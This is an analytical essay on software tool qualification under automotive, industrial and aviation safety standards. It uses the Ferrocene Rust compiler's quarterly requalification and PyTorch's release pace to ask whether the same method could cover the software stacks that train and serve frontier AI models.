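# Can Tool Qualification Keep Up with Frontier AI Development?

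## What tool qualification asks for, and what it would have to cover

Tool qualification means gathering documented evidence that engineers can trust a specific version of a software tool for a specific use in making a safety-critical product. It comes from industries such as aviation, car-making and railways, where software controls machinery that can kill people. Engineers in these industries write only part of the final product by hand. A compiler translates their source code into instructions for a processor, a code generator may write source code from a diagram, and other tools test the result or scan it for mistakes. All of these tools are large programs that have bugs themselves.

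A faulty tool can do harm in two ways. It can insert an error into the product, as when a compiler produces instructions that don't match the source code and gives no error message (a miscompilation). Or it can fail to reveal an existing error, as when a code checker passes a program it should have rejected. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Compliance with ISO 26262* (Bagnara, 2020) makes this distinction between compilers and checkers, and adds that the demands on a checker rise once a team uses its results to justify dropping some tests.

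Developers of frontier AI models depend on tools at least as heavily, because nobody writes a model's weights by hand. A long chain of software produces the weights, and another chain uses them to generate answers for users. The aviation and automotive standards do not govern this software, so applying them to AI is an analogy. How well the analogy fits depends on what the standards require.

### How ISO 26262 classifies a tool

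ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and clause 11 of its Part 8 covers software tools. The current edition dates from 2018, and a committee is working on a third. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) puts its publication in the second quarter of 2028.

The team first writes a plan that states which tool it will use, in what configuration, for what task, on what machines, and for how critical a function. Criticality is measured by the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The team then evaluates the tool based on two judgements.

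One is tool impact (TI), which is whether a malfunction of the tool could put an error into the safety-related product or let one through. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, a team may choose TI1 only if it can argue that no such possibility exists, and must otherwise choose TI2. A compiler is TI2, while a tool is TI1 if its data never reaches the safety-related parts of the product and it plays no part in testing them.

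The other is tool error detection (TD), which rates the team's confidence that something would prevent the malfunction or catch the wrong output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3. The rating depends mostly on the process around the tool. In *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262*, Conrad, Munier and Rauch list tests, reviews and guidelines, as well as any monitoring built into the tool. The team does not need to know of an actual bug. It considers what could go wrong in a tool of this type, such as a loss of data in an output file, and where in the process someone would notice.

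The two judgements together give the tool confidence level (TCL), by a table that Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* reproduces:

| Tool impact | Tool error detection | Tool confidence level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | any | TCL1 | no qualification |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | no qualification |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | qualification |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | qualification, with most rigour |

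The standard offers four methods for qualifying a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, and how strongly it recommends each depends partly on the ASIL. The team can cite a documented history of relevant use, have someone assess how the vendor developed the tool, validate the tool by testing it against the requirements of the intended use, or choose a tool whose vendor followed a safety standard from the start. For a TCL3 tool on an ASIL D function, the standard most strongly recommends the last two methods, according to Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*. An independent party then reviews the paperwork.

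Validation is the most laborious of these for a compiler. Bagnara, whose company sells code-analysis tools, estimates that a proper suite needs tens of thousands of tests, and uses a small example to show why testing the product's source code is not a substitute. A short C function loops from zero up to a number *n* and keeps a running total. A single test with *n* = 1 executes every line of the source and, if the compiler does not optimise, all of the machine code. With aggressive optimisation, the compiler adds separate paths that handle longer loops four numbers at a time, and the test never reaches them. By Bagnara's figures, tests that achieve full coverage of the source under a strict measure reach only 50% to 80% of the machine code, so they could miss a miscompilation in the rest.

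### The same question in other industries

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 26262 is based on it. Its second edition, from 2010, sorts tools into three classes, and EL-Sayed (2024) gives examples of each in *IEC 61508*. T1 tools, such as a text editor, contribute nothing to the executable code. T2 tools, such as a static analyser, can miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as an optimising compiler, produce output that ends up in the product. A tool's class depends on what it does, and later checks do not change it. In *ISO 26262*, a paper on analysing whole chains of tools, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues object that this leaves no way to avoid qualifying a T3 tool. Conrad and colleagues read the standard more leniently. On their reading, a team that lacks evidence about the tool can instead take measures to uncover the tool's errors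 in the application at hand, such as running the generated program side by side with the original model.

The third edition will probably settle that disagreement in favour of checking. IEC (2026) lists an annex of new requirements for such tools among the main changes. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected release date. In the draft that EL-Sayed summarises, the evidence a team needs runs from level 1 to level 4 and depends partly on where an error would show. At the highest of four grades of safety impact, a tool that can insert errors needs level 4 evidence if there is no way to detect them, level 3 if they would show in data derived from the tool's output, and level 1 if they would show in the output itself. At the two lowest grades, a check on the direct output removes the requirement.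 These levels may have changed since that draft.

Aviation has a separate document for tools, DO-330, which works alongside DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A table from the verification firm Rapita Systems shows that a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software falls between TQL-1 and TQL-4, depending on how critical that software is. Tools that can only miss errors fall at TQL-4 or TQL-5. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of the two bodies behind these documents, counts 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5, and places most tools at TQL-5. The same group's *FTP1009* explains that for a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools used to build it also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. The levels have not changed,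 and the European regulator's guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, still refers to DO-178C.

### Checking the output instead of the tool

In aviation, DO-178C requires developers to verify their software. A tool needs qualification only when it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the required activities and nobody verifies its output independently of the tool. The Forum gives the example of the compiler, which typical safety-critical aerospace projects use unqualified because testing of the finished application covers its output.

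The TD1 row of ISO 26262's table gives the same result. Texas Instruments compares the automotive, aviation and general industrial standards and concludes that under all of them a team can use an unqualified tool if the process is very likely to detect the tool's potential errors.

Conrad and colleagues, who worked at the toolmaker MathWorks and the certification body TÜV SÜD, applied this to a commercial code generator under a 2009 draft of the standard. The generator was rated TCL1 when users ran the full sequence of recommended checks on models and generated code. With only part of the sequence, it was rated TCL2 and needed qualification. Slotosch and colleagues analyzed a real automotive chain of 37 tools with 136 distinct uses. Under the existing process, 11 tools needed qualification, but after the team added some checks, only one did. Many of the added checks took little effort, such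 as logging every compiler call and having someone inspect the log for wrong options. The analysis took between half a day and five days per tool. Other companies may not see the same reduction, since this was only one tool chain and most of the authors worked for Validas, a Munich firm that sells such analyses.

TCL1 is not a mark of quality either. Validas itself warns that it means "don't trust the tool", and that TCL1 can cost more than qualification when checking requires people to read code. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* calls it a common misconception that every tool should be TCL1.

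To see how far the classification depends on the process, suppose a supplier uses an optimising C compiler to build the software for an electric brake, an ASIL D function. A miscompilation could stop the brake from working, so the compiler is TI2 whatever else the supplier does.

In one scenario, the engineers test their source code on desktop computers with a different compiler, then build the release with optimisation on and ship it after a short trial. They would catch a miscompilation in the release only by luck. This puts the compiler at TD3 and therefore TCL3, so the supplier has to qualify it. Texas Instruments also puts compilers at TCL3 in the documentation for its qualification kit.

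In a second case, the compiler, its version and its options stay the same, but the process changes. The engineers run their tests on the release build, on the chip that will go into the car, and compare every result with a value worked out from the requirements. They measure coverage on the machine code and add tests until every branch is covered. They also build the program with another vendor's compiler and compare how the two builds behave. *Rule A1-2-1*, a coding rule for safety-related C++, lists machine-code coverage and diverse compilers among the measures that can improve error detection. If the assessor agrees that confidence in error detection is now high, the compiler is TD1 and TCL1, and needs no qualification. According to the same rule, however, the compiler still ends up at TCL2 or TCL3 in most automotive applications.

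Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "independent". Slotosch and colleagues point out that the test program usually goes through the same compiler as the product, so a compiler bug that damages the code for comparing results can make a wrong answer register as a pass. Two compilers from different vendors may share a bought-in component that reads the source code, along with its bugs. In its draft definitions for the new IEC 61508, IEC (2025) tries to be more precise by calling verification of a tool's output "direct" only if it depends on no other software tool, and "indirect" if it does. Read literally, that makes almost any automated comparison indirect, including every comparison an AI developer could run at scale. An indirect check can still earn credit, but the team also has to defend the software that performs it.

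### Why the evidence goes out of date

All of this evidence applies only to a particular use of the tool. Bagnara says that a team can qualify a tool only in the context where the team will use it and that responsibility stays with the user, and calls talk of "certified tools" a "marketing hoax". Validation has to take place in the user's own environment with the exact configuration used in production.

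The strictness has a technical reason. The 1999 C standard leaves 112 behaviours for each compiler to define, and command-line options change many of them. By Bagnara's count, the widely used compiler GCC can implement more than a hundred thousand dialects of C on ordinary PC processors. Changing a single option can be enough to switch dialects, and tests of one dialect are weak evidence about another.

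A team must therefore reconsider a tool's qualification when it changes an option, gives the tool a new task, moves it to a different operating system or processor, or uses it on a more critical function than the plan allowed for. The same applies to a new version of the tool, and IEC 61508 explicitly requires the team to qualify each one. Instead of starting over, the team can sometimes do what Conrad and colleagues call a "delta qualification", which reuses the evidence for an earlier version and concentrates on what has changed. That works well when the list of changes is short and someone can say with confidence what each of them affects.

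In practice, most safety-critical projects use a configuration freeze: the team fixes the exact versions and settings of all its tools so that the evidence stays valid. IEC 61508 supports this by requiring projects to record T2 and T3 tools in the configuration baseline, the official inventory of what went into a build. A frozen project forgoes later improvements and keeps the frozen version's bugs, along with a list of workarounds. A car programme that runs for years on a stable design can accept this. How long a tool can stay frozen varies widely. Ferrocene's makers requalify the Rust compiler every quarter, while the AI framework PyTorch takes in thousands of changes per release.

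### The software behind a frontier model

The training and serving stack is all the software that turns a model's definition into trained weights and uses those weights to answer users. An engineer describes the model in a fairly short program, using a framework such as PyTorch, and the framework works out how each weight should change after every training step. A compiler rearranges and merges the program's arithmetic operations into code that suits the chip. The arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs that each perform one numerical operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an accelerator chip such as a GPU. Specialists write some kernels by hand, and the compiler generates others. No single chip can hold a frontier model, so a communication library moves numbers between thousands of chips and adds up their partial results. A cluster scheduler assigns machines to jobs and finds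 replacements when machines fail. Checkpointing software saves the state of the run at intervals so that training can resume from the last save after a failure. After training, a serving engine loads the weights, groups requests from many users and computes the answers piece by piece, often with its own compiler and kernels.

Most of these layers can have silent bugs, which make results wrong without a crash or a warning. A kernel may round in the wrong place, or the communication library may count one chip's contribution twice. A checkpoint loader may restore the weights but lose the record of recent updates that the training method relies on. Each of these bugs would put its layer at TI2. Only the scheduler could plausibly be rated TI1, but not if it also picks the checkpoint from which a job restarts.

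Tool impact is also harder to classify for a general-purpose model. In a car, TI2 means that a tool error could violate a safety requirement, and the manufacturer has a list of those requirements from its hazard analysis. A general-purpose model has no agreed list, and no equivalent of the ASIL to set how strict the evidence should be. A developer would have to define both before the classification meant much.

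Tool error detection depends on which errors a check can reveal. The natural check for numerical software is a reference implementation, a simple, slow version of the computation that engineers trust to give the right answer. Differential testing runs the same input through two implementations and treats a disagreement as a sign of a bug. Correct runs can also differ numerically, and a disagreement smaller than those differences, known as the noise floor, doesn't show whether there is a bug.

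The noise floor exists because computers round. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 after adding the 1 gives 0, while subtracting it before gives 1. Chips that work in parallel add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so two correct programs will often give slightly different results, and a tester has to decide how much difference to tolerate. The brake supplier with two compilers mostly avoids this problem because the outputs of much of its kind of software should match exactly.

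### Whether it can be done for AI

Validas, which sells tool classification and qualification and so has an interest in the answer, holds that qualification can keep up with frontier AI development "without grinding delivery to a halt". In its method, the team classifies every tool in the chain and qualifies only those it has to rely on. Validas says that training tools can often be TCL1, because cross-validation and tests of the model's behaviour will catch their mistakes, and that tools that prepare data or verify the model should be TCL3, because an error there can hide defects introduced upstream. Qualifying a verification tool can take fairly little work. The firm's example is the accuracy metric, which is the share of classifications that are correct. A tester writes cases that cover the possible combinations of right and wrong answers, including edge cases such as an empty data set,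 and checks that the tool computes the right figure for each.

Guo, writing for the chipmaker Renesas, takes a different view of training frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. For a network that recognises traffic lights, Guo considers it almost impossible to judge whether the model is correct by examining it or by watching it work in an application. Guo therefore rates the training tool TD3, which makes it TCL3. More testing is one way to avoid qualification, according to Guo. The tool stays at TD3 with 500 test images, but could reach TD1 with a much larger number.

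More test images help, up to a point. If a model classifies 95% of images correctly, the standard error of that figure is about one percentage point with 500 images and about a tenth of a point with 50,000. A tool fault that lowers accuracy by half a point would be clear only in the larger test, and only if the team knew what accuracy to expect, which it usually doesn't. Two sound training runs that start from different random numbers also differ a little, however many test images are used, so a small loss of accuracy from a tool fault can look like normal variation. The TCL1 rating that Validas gives to training tools therefore seems safe for faults that wreck a model, but doubtful for faults that degrade it or affect behaviour nobody thought to test. This second group is large for a frontier model because its range of uses is open-ended.

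The opposing claim is that cost, pace and scale rule out qualification. Drone developers have made a similar complaint in aviation, saying that tool qualification limits the tools they can use and restrains innovation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replied that DO-330 is less daunting than it looks, since most tools face only the 14 objectives of TQL-5. That reply is little help to an AI developer, because most layers of the training stack can alter the product, unlike the tools the Forum describes.

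Few figures exist for the effort qualification takes. Slotosch and colleagues assume ten working days to qualify one tool, and much more without a ready-made kit. A component that changes every day would be out of date long before then. Bagnara estimates that a good kit cuts the effort by a factor of ten to a hundred, but a vendor has to maintain the kit for the version in use, and much of the AI stack is open-source software with no such vendor. Large open-source projects that run automated tests on every change do have some quality control, contrary to Guo's claim that open-source tools have none, but those tests were not written as evidence for an assessor. Scale adds to the work, because the evidence applies to only one environment, and a cluster of thousands of machines rarely stays the same for long.

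These objections apply most to qualifying the tools themselves. They apply less to checking outputs, since a computer can repeat an automated check on every new build. Output checks are limited by the noise floor and by whether anyone has a reference worth comparing with.

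## Ferrocene: a compiler requalified every three months

Ferrocene is the strongest counterexample to the claim that qualification needs a tool that stands still. It is a version of the compiler for Rust, an open-source programming language designed to rule out many of the memory errors that C and C++ allow. Ferrous Systems, a Berlin company, builds Ferrocene from the public Rust source code and sells it to makers of safety-critical products. The German certification body TÜV SÜD has qualified it for functions up to ASIL D under ISO 26262, and up to SIL 3 under IEC 61508, whose safety integrity levels run from 1 to 4. The automotive qualification is for TCL3, the tool confidence level that demands the most evidence, according to Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 25.08.0 now available!*

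### The release record

The newsletter This Week in Rust (2025) counted 456 merged code changes to the Rust project in one week of November 2025 and 509 the week after. At that rate, about 6,000 changes build up in three months, which is comparable to the thousands that go into a PyTorch release. Only some of the Rust changes touch the compiler, because the counts cover the whole project.

Rust's developers publish a new version about every six weeks. Ferrocene's *Safety-qualified Rust for critical systems* describes a three-month release cycle, so each Ferrocene release advances by two or three Rust versions. Ferrous Systems took some time to reach this pace. In *Officially Qualified*, Florian and Pietro announced the first qualification in autumn 2023, for a release based on Rust 1.68. Ferrous Systems reported that the 24.05 release then jumped eight versions to Rust 1.76. Releases since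 August 2025 have advanced by fewer versions at a time. In the table, "core" is the most basic part of Rust's standard library.

| Ferrocene release | Rust versions taken in | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 25.08 | 1.87 and 1.88 | certification of core postponed |
| 25.11 | 1.89 and 1.90 | first certified part of core |
| 26.02 | 1.91 and 1.92 | certified part of core grows by 78% |
| 26.05 | 1.93 to 1.95 | text formatting certified; Red Hat's car operating system supported |
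| 26.08 | 1.96 and 1.97 | three more qualified platforms |

Release dates show the delay between a Rust version and its qualified counterpart. The Rust Blog published *Rust 1.90.0* (2025) on 18 September 2025, and Ferrous Systems announced the Ferrocene release containing that version 76 days later, on 3 December. Ana (2026) announced the newest release in *Ferrocene 26.08.0 now available* on 16 October 2026. The earliest Rust version in that release, 1.96.0, was then 141 days old, and the latest, 1.97.1, was 92 days old.

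The 26.05 release was probably about as late. Its newest Rust version came out on 16 April 2026, according to overctrl's *release notes* (2026). A Ferrous Systems training course uses a 26.05 beta dated 12 July as an example of a version name. If that beta was a real build, the qualified release came at least 87 days after the Rust version.

The delay is therefore around three months, and the 2026 releases came out later than their version numbers indicate. Releasebot's *Rust Release Notes* dates Rust 1.100.0 to 12 November 2026, so by then users of the newest Ferrocene were three versions behind. A team that always upgrades to the latest qualified release gets a compiler about three months old and uses it until it is about six months old.

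Ferrous Systems tries to support each stable release for two years, according to its *What is Ferrocene?*, so a team can also stay on its current release. Each release is a frozen version with its own evidence. Teams therefore still freeze their configuration, but a new version to freeze on comes out every few months.

Some engineers want frequent requalification. *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (LeVasseur, 2026) reports on the Rust project's interviews with engineers in the automotive, industrial, aerospace and medical industries. One, at an automotive supplier, said that older compilers tend to have more bugs and become hard to justify, contrary to the traditional view that age makes a tool safer. Another, at a major carmaker, described having to downgrade third-party Rust packages to work with a frozen compiler, because their authors write them for the latest one.

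### How the evidence keeps up

Ferrous Systems practises what can be called continuous requalification. It produces most of the evidence automatically with every code change, which leaves less to do for each release.

The evidence starts with a specification, because a test can show that a compiler is correct only if something defines correct behaviour. Ferrous Systems wrote the Ferrocene Language Specification with AdaCore, a company experienced in documentation for safety certification, and drew on Rust's existing documentation. AdaCore's *Announcing Publication of the Draft Ferrocene Language Specification* presented a first draft in July 2022, five months after the companies announced their partnership. Ferrous Systems' *Introducing the Ferrocene Language Specification* describes qualifying the compiler as "primarily an exercise in documentation". In 2025 the Rust project set up a team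 that now keeps the specification up to date as the language changes.

Engineers then link each test to the part of the specification it checks. This lets an assessor find the tests for any rule of the language and easily spot rules that have none. In *Rust*, a talk for Siemens, Ferrous Systems manager Gilcher (2023) calls this work "repetitive and boring" and advises teams to start early and do a few hours at a time.

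A program called a merge queue keeps the tests passing. It takes approved changes in order, combines each with the current code, runs the full test suite on the result, and accepts the change only if everything passes. The Rust project uses one, although it sometimes tests several changes together, as rustc-dev-guide's *Testing with CI* explains. Ferrous Systems runs its own queue and includes the qualification documents, and the links between tests and specification, in the test suite. The queue rejects a change that breaks one of those links even if the compiler still works, which prevents the documents from falling behind the code.

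Ferrous Systems also keeps its compiler almost identical to the public one and imports the public changes every day. Many compiler vendors instead take one version, modify it, qualify it and sell it. In *Qualifying Rust without forking*, Florian warns that such a vendor can get stuck on an old version once the public project moves in another direction. Shortly before the first qualification, Pietro wrote in *How Ferrocene improves Rust* that after two years of work, the only differences from public Rust in the compiler and library code were support for an extra operating system and a temporary version of a feature that the company planned to contribute.

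When Ferrous Systems needs a change, it proposes the change to the Rust project. One such change made Rust's test suite report an error whenever an instruction to skip a test was invalid, which revealed tests that the suite had been skipping by accident. This matters for qualification because a skipped test can be mistaken for evidence.

Florian says every build goes through the whole automated process, but the company may not fully qualify every version because that takes "quite some human effort". Only the stable releases come with support guarantees. For these, Ferrous Systems tracks known problems and gives subscribers the list so they can avoid the affected features or apply a workaround. According to Ferrous Systems, anyone can read the qualification documents for the latest code, and customers can also read those for each release.

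Ferrocene's code is nearly the same as Rust's, so a release should have most of the bugs of the Rust versions it is built from. Customers pay for the evidence, tests on more platforms, and support. Most of this account comes from the company that sells Ferrocene, though TÜV SÜD's certificate is independent confirmation that the process satisfied an assessor. The certificate doesn't show that qualified releases miscompile less code than ordinary Rust does.

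### What the qualification leaves out

The qualification covers the compiler and the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program. It doesn't cover cargo, the tool that most Rust programmers use to download packages and run builds. Ferrous Systems says that internet-connected tools are hard to qualify, and that a team can call the compiler from a simple script instead.

Qualification also covers only some compiler options. Programmers can normally have the compiler generate code for a particular processor model. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!* announced qualified support for this option on two platforms, with one processor model on each. This limit is consistent with Bagnara's warning that changing one option can weaken the evidence from earlier tests.

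The largest omission is library code. In *Ferrocene released as open source*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, farnz (2023) explains why it must be assessed differently from the compiler. An assessor qualifies a compiler as a tool because it never runs in the finished product, but has to certify that library functions, which do run there, meet the product's safety requirements. Rust's standard library has three main layers: core, alloc (which manages memory) and std (which adds services such as files and networking). So far, TÜV SÜD has certified only part of core.

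Ferrous Systems planned the first certified part for 25.08 but postponed it by one release after final checks revealed a problem in how the company measured test coverage. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 25.11.0 now available!* announced certification to SIL 2. The next release raised the number of certified functions from 2,903 to 5,169 and added certification to ASIL B, according to *Ferrocene 26.02.0 now available!* The 26.05 release added text formatting, which programs need for readable error messages, and an optional compiler warning whenever a program uses uncertified code.

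The library certificate only goes up to ASIL B, while the compiler's goes up to ASIL D. A supplier that builds an ASIL D brake with Ferrocene can cite the compiler's qualification, but has to make its own safety case for any library functions it uses. Third-party packages are even harder to justify. In the Rust project's interviews, teams working at higher safety levels said they avoid such packages, rewrite them, or put them behind an interface that makes them easy to replace. According to LeVasseur, the rising cost of evidence gives teams a strong incentive to keep the most critical logic in as little code as possible.

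The quarterly cycle therefore depends partly on a narrow scope. TÜV SÜD qualifies two programs and certifies a slowly growing set of functions, rather than everything a Rust developer installs.

### What it costs

Ferrous Systems charges €25 a month or €240 a year per user. The price has not changed since the first sales in 2023, when customers had to order at least ten licences. A subscription includes every supported release, the list of known problems and basic support. Longer support and signed copies of the qualification documents are available by arrangement.

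The price can be low even if qualification is expensive, because many customers share the cost. About 420 annual subscriptions would pay for one engineer, if an engineer costs €100,000 a year.

Gilcher's timeline gives a rough idea of the effort behind the first qualification. Ferrous Systems studied feasibility in 2021, wrote the specification and much of the other documentation in 2022, and obtained the certificate in October 2023. The company then had 20 people, who also ran training courses and took on other projects. If all 20 had worked only on the qualification for three years, the total would be 60 person-years. The company's actual effort was probably far lower, but this estimate excludes AdaCore's work.

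Two other published figures do not show how much work it takes to requalify a compiler each quarter. Slotosch and colleagues assumed ten days per tool for a user with a ready-made kit, whereas Ferrous Systems had to create the evidence from scratch. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counted DO-330's objectives, not the hours needed to meet them.

Customers also pay for extensions. Sonair, which makes an ultrasonic sensor, and Kiteshield, a project to make mixed traffic in mines safe, helped fund the first certified part of core, which every Ferrocene customer can now use. *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Railway Signaling* (Jessie, 2026) announced a similar partnership with Universal Signalling, a British company that needs qualification documents for a railway standard.

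Without such customers, the work can lapse. LeVasseur gives the example of modified condition/decision coverage, a strict measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. The Rust compiler once had initial support for it, but the effort stalled because safety-critical companies didn't stay involved. The code made the rest of the coverage tools harder to maintain, and the Rust developers removed it. Companies are now organising a second attempt.

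### A larger codebase: Red Hat's operating system for cars

Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System is a version of Linux for cars and is much larger than a compiler. Red Hat builds it on its general-purpose Linux product, which gets regular updates. In a description that Ferrous Systems quotes, Red Hat says the system is certified to ISO 26262 ASIL B and also supports "continuous innovation through open source communities". Red Hat (2026) announced in October that it was working with Ferrous Systems to offer qualified Rust on the system.

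This suggests that size alone doesn't rule out certification, even for open-source code that thousands of people change. The evidence is weaker than Ferrocene's release record, because the description is marketing and doesn't show how much work each update takes or how long customers wait for it. The certificate is also for ASIL B, two levels below the strictest.

### What would carry over to an AI framework

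Ferrocene's method of qualifying a Rust compiler every quarter relies on a specification, tests that clearly pass or fail, a limited set of platforms, and customers who use the same code. PyTorch would struggle to keep that schedule, and its pace of change alone can't explain why, since Rust also changes quickly.

An AI framework could have a specification. Rust had none suitable for qualification until two companies wrote one, and many framework operations have simple mathematical definitions. The difficulty is rounding, because a specification for matrix multiplication has to state how far each result may differ from the exact product, for every number format and matrix size. For a sum of *n* products in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual worst-case bound on the error is about *n* × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values. With 10,000 products, the bound is 0.06% of that sum.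 Typical errors grow more like the square root of *n*, so they would be about a hundred times smaller. A specification based on the worst case would therefore allow bugs that cause errors far larger than ordinary rounding, but a stricter one would sometimes reject correct code.

The same problem affects the merge queue, which depends on each test passing or failing reliably. Most compiler tests do, because the compiled program either prints the expected text or doesn't, but random variation can change the result of a numerical test near the noise floor. If a framework had 20,000 such tests and each failed by chance once in 10,000 runs, a correct change would pass the whole suite only about 14% of the time. Engineers would have to repeat tests or widen the tolerances, and wider tolerances would let more silent bugs through.

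Some parts of the training and serving stack avoid this difficulty because they have exact expected outputs. A checkpoint should contain the same bits after loading as before saving. A data loader should deliver each example in the planned order, and the software that reads a run's settings should pass them on unchanged. Ferrocene's method could apply to these parts almost as it stands. Numerical operations can sometimes have exact expected outputs too, if engineers force the chip to add numbers in a fixed order. But that usually makes them slower, and the test then covers a different configuration from the fast one used in production.

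The list of platforms is less of an obstacle than it appears. Ferrocene 25.08 supported only a few combinations of processor and operating system, and Ferrous Systems has added others gradually. A single AI developer may also use only a few types of accelerator chip. But a compiler runs on one machine, while a training run divides its work among thousands of chips. Some errors appear only when the work is divided in a particular way, so testing the framework on each type of chip would miss them.

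AI developers could afford the cost more easily than Ferrocene's customers, but would find it harder to share. A frontier developer could pay for 60 person-years of work by itself. Ferrocene's customers all use the same nearly unmodified compiler, so evidence that one of them funds is useful to the rest. But an AI developer that rewrites parts of its framework for speed can't rely on evidence about the public version. To keep the two versions the same, it would have to publish its changes, including some that give it an advantage over competitors.

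The three-month delay also matters more in AI. Engineers interviewed by the Rust project build products that last 15 to 20 years, so they lose little by waiting a quarter for a compiler. A developer that trains new models every few months might have to wait most of a development cycle, just when it needs new kernels for a new chip or model design.

Much of that delay probably comes from the human review and the certificate rather than the automated tests, which Ferrous Systems runs on every build. An AI developer could adopt only the automated part by writing specifications for its most important components, linking tests to those specifications, and blocking any change that breaks a test or a link. It would then have up-to-date evidence for the version it runs, though no assessor's certificate.

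## PyTorch: release pace, silent bugs and the lag of a qualified version

A developer applying Ferrocene's process to PyTorch would first have to choose which version to qualify, because PyTorch reaches users through several channels that are updated at different rates.

### How often PyTorch changes

PyTorch's source code changes many times a day, but its official releases are about two months apart, so the claim that AI frameworks change weekly fits neither. PyTorch (2026) counted 2,995 commits, or recorded code changes, from 487 contributors in the eight weeks between versions 2.13 and 2.14, which is about 53 a day. Official releases used to be quarterly. In January, PyTorch (2026) announced a move to one every two months, and the latest releases have kept to that schedule. The newest is 2.15, in which PyTorch (2026) counted 3,117 commits.

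| Version | Release date | Commits since the previous version | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 21 January 2026 | 4,160 | 536 |
| 2.13 | 8 July 2026 | 3,328 | 526 |
| 2.14 | 2 September 2026 | 2,995 | 487 |
| 2.15 | 28 October 2026 | 3,117 | 583 |

Version 2.10 took in about 320 commits a week, if its cycle lasted a full quarter, and the last two releases took in 375 to 390. That is no faster than the Rust project's pace, although the two projects' changes may differ in size. Smaller releases suit a delta qualification, but 3,000 changes is still a long list. The amount to qualify is also growing. PyTorch had rules for dividing 585 of its operations among several chips in January 2026, and 1,239 by September.

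In a branch cut before each release, the developers copy the code into a separate line for final testing and fixes while other work continues. For 2.13, PyTorch (2026) scheduled the cut for the week of 8 June, about a month before the release. For 2.14, PyTorch (2026) shortened this period to about three weeks by making the cut a week later and keeping the release date. Both schedules allow two weeks between the cut and the final release candidate, the build that the developers intend to publish. The time between the final candidate and the release therefore fell from about 16 days to 9. Nine days is enough for an outside team to run an automated test suite, but probably not for the human review that a certificate requires.

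Some users get new code sooner through PyTorch's nightly builds. In August 2025, a post on PyTorch's developer forum announced nightly builds for a new version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips. NVIDIA also packages PyTorch with its own libraries in a container, a ready-to-run bundle of software. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release Notes* list 108 of these containers in the 112 months from April 2017 to July 2026. A company can therefore test a fixed combination of framework and libraries nearly every month for nine years, though ordinary testing is not the same as evidence for a specific safety-critical use.

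Serving software changes even faster. Simpson (2026) reports in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* that vLLM, an open-source serving engine, has a new release every two weeks. Its developers recently removed the older of its two components for executing models, deleting 37,000 lines of code. A team relying on evidence about the old component would have to gather new evidence for its replacement.

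### How far behind a qualified version would be

If qualification takes *L* months and a new version comes out every *R* months, the qualified version is *L*/*R* releases behind on the day it becomes available. With six months of qualification and two months between releases, it is three releases behind. The last three PyTorch releases contained 9,440 commits, so the qualified version would lack about 9,000 changes.

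| Time to qualify | PyTorch (every two months) | NVIDIA container (monthly) | vLLM (every two weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3 releases behind | 6 | 13 |
| Three months | 1.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| One month | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Counting releases can exaggerate the effect of a faster schedule. When PyTorch began releasing more often than quarterly, a version that took six months to qualify ended up three releases behind instead of two. But the amount of new code that version lacks depends on how fast the developers write it, and their pace changed much less.

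The formula also gives only the minimum lag. A team that qualifies one version at a time starts using each version when it is six months old and replaces it when it is about twelve months old, so the team's lag grows from three releases to six. To stay between three and four releases behind, it would have to start qualifying every release as it came out and run three qualifications at once. Even on that schedule, a laboratory would still be using PyTorch 2.12 in early December 2026, because 2.13 would not be qualified until January.

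A laboratory using an older version would probably lose the most by missing support for new chips. PyTorch's compiler gained support for Rubin, a new generation of NVIDIA chips, in version 2.14. A laboratory on 2.12 would have to write that support itself, do without the compiler on its newest machines, or use an unqualified version. In Simpson's figures for vLLM, a Rubin system produces 58 times as much total output as a system of the previous generation when each user receives 387 tokens (pieces of words) a second. That is a very demanding setting, and the difference is probably much smaller at ordinary speeds.

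The laboratory would also lack support for new kinds of layer. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks. Before PyTorch 2.14, engineers who wanted the compiler to handle such a choice had to nest two-way branches, which PyTorch calls "a practical barrier". Version 2.14 offers a single multi-way branch and also lets a training job regroup after a machine fails, without restarting from scratch. PyTorch 2.13 added a function that cuts peak memory use by up to a factor of four when training language models with large vocabularies.

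New versions also fix bugs. Version 2.14 fixed one in a communication backend, where chips that share memory use part of it to signal to each other. PyTorch had never set that part to zero after reserving it, so the signals had no reliable starting value. A laboratory can copy a single fix into its older version, but this changes the qualified configuration and requires another delta qualification. Someone also has to decide which fixes matter. Simpson reports that PyTorch's contributors closed more than 3,000 open issues in one month, clearing a backlog about TorchScript, a deprecated component. To produce a list of known problems like the one Ferrocene's customers receive, someone would have to sort through reports on that scale.

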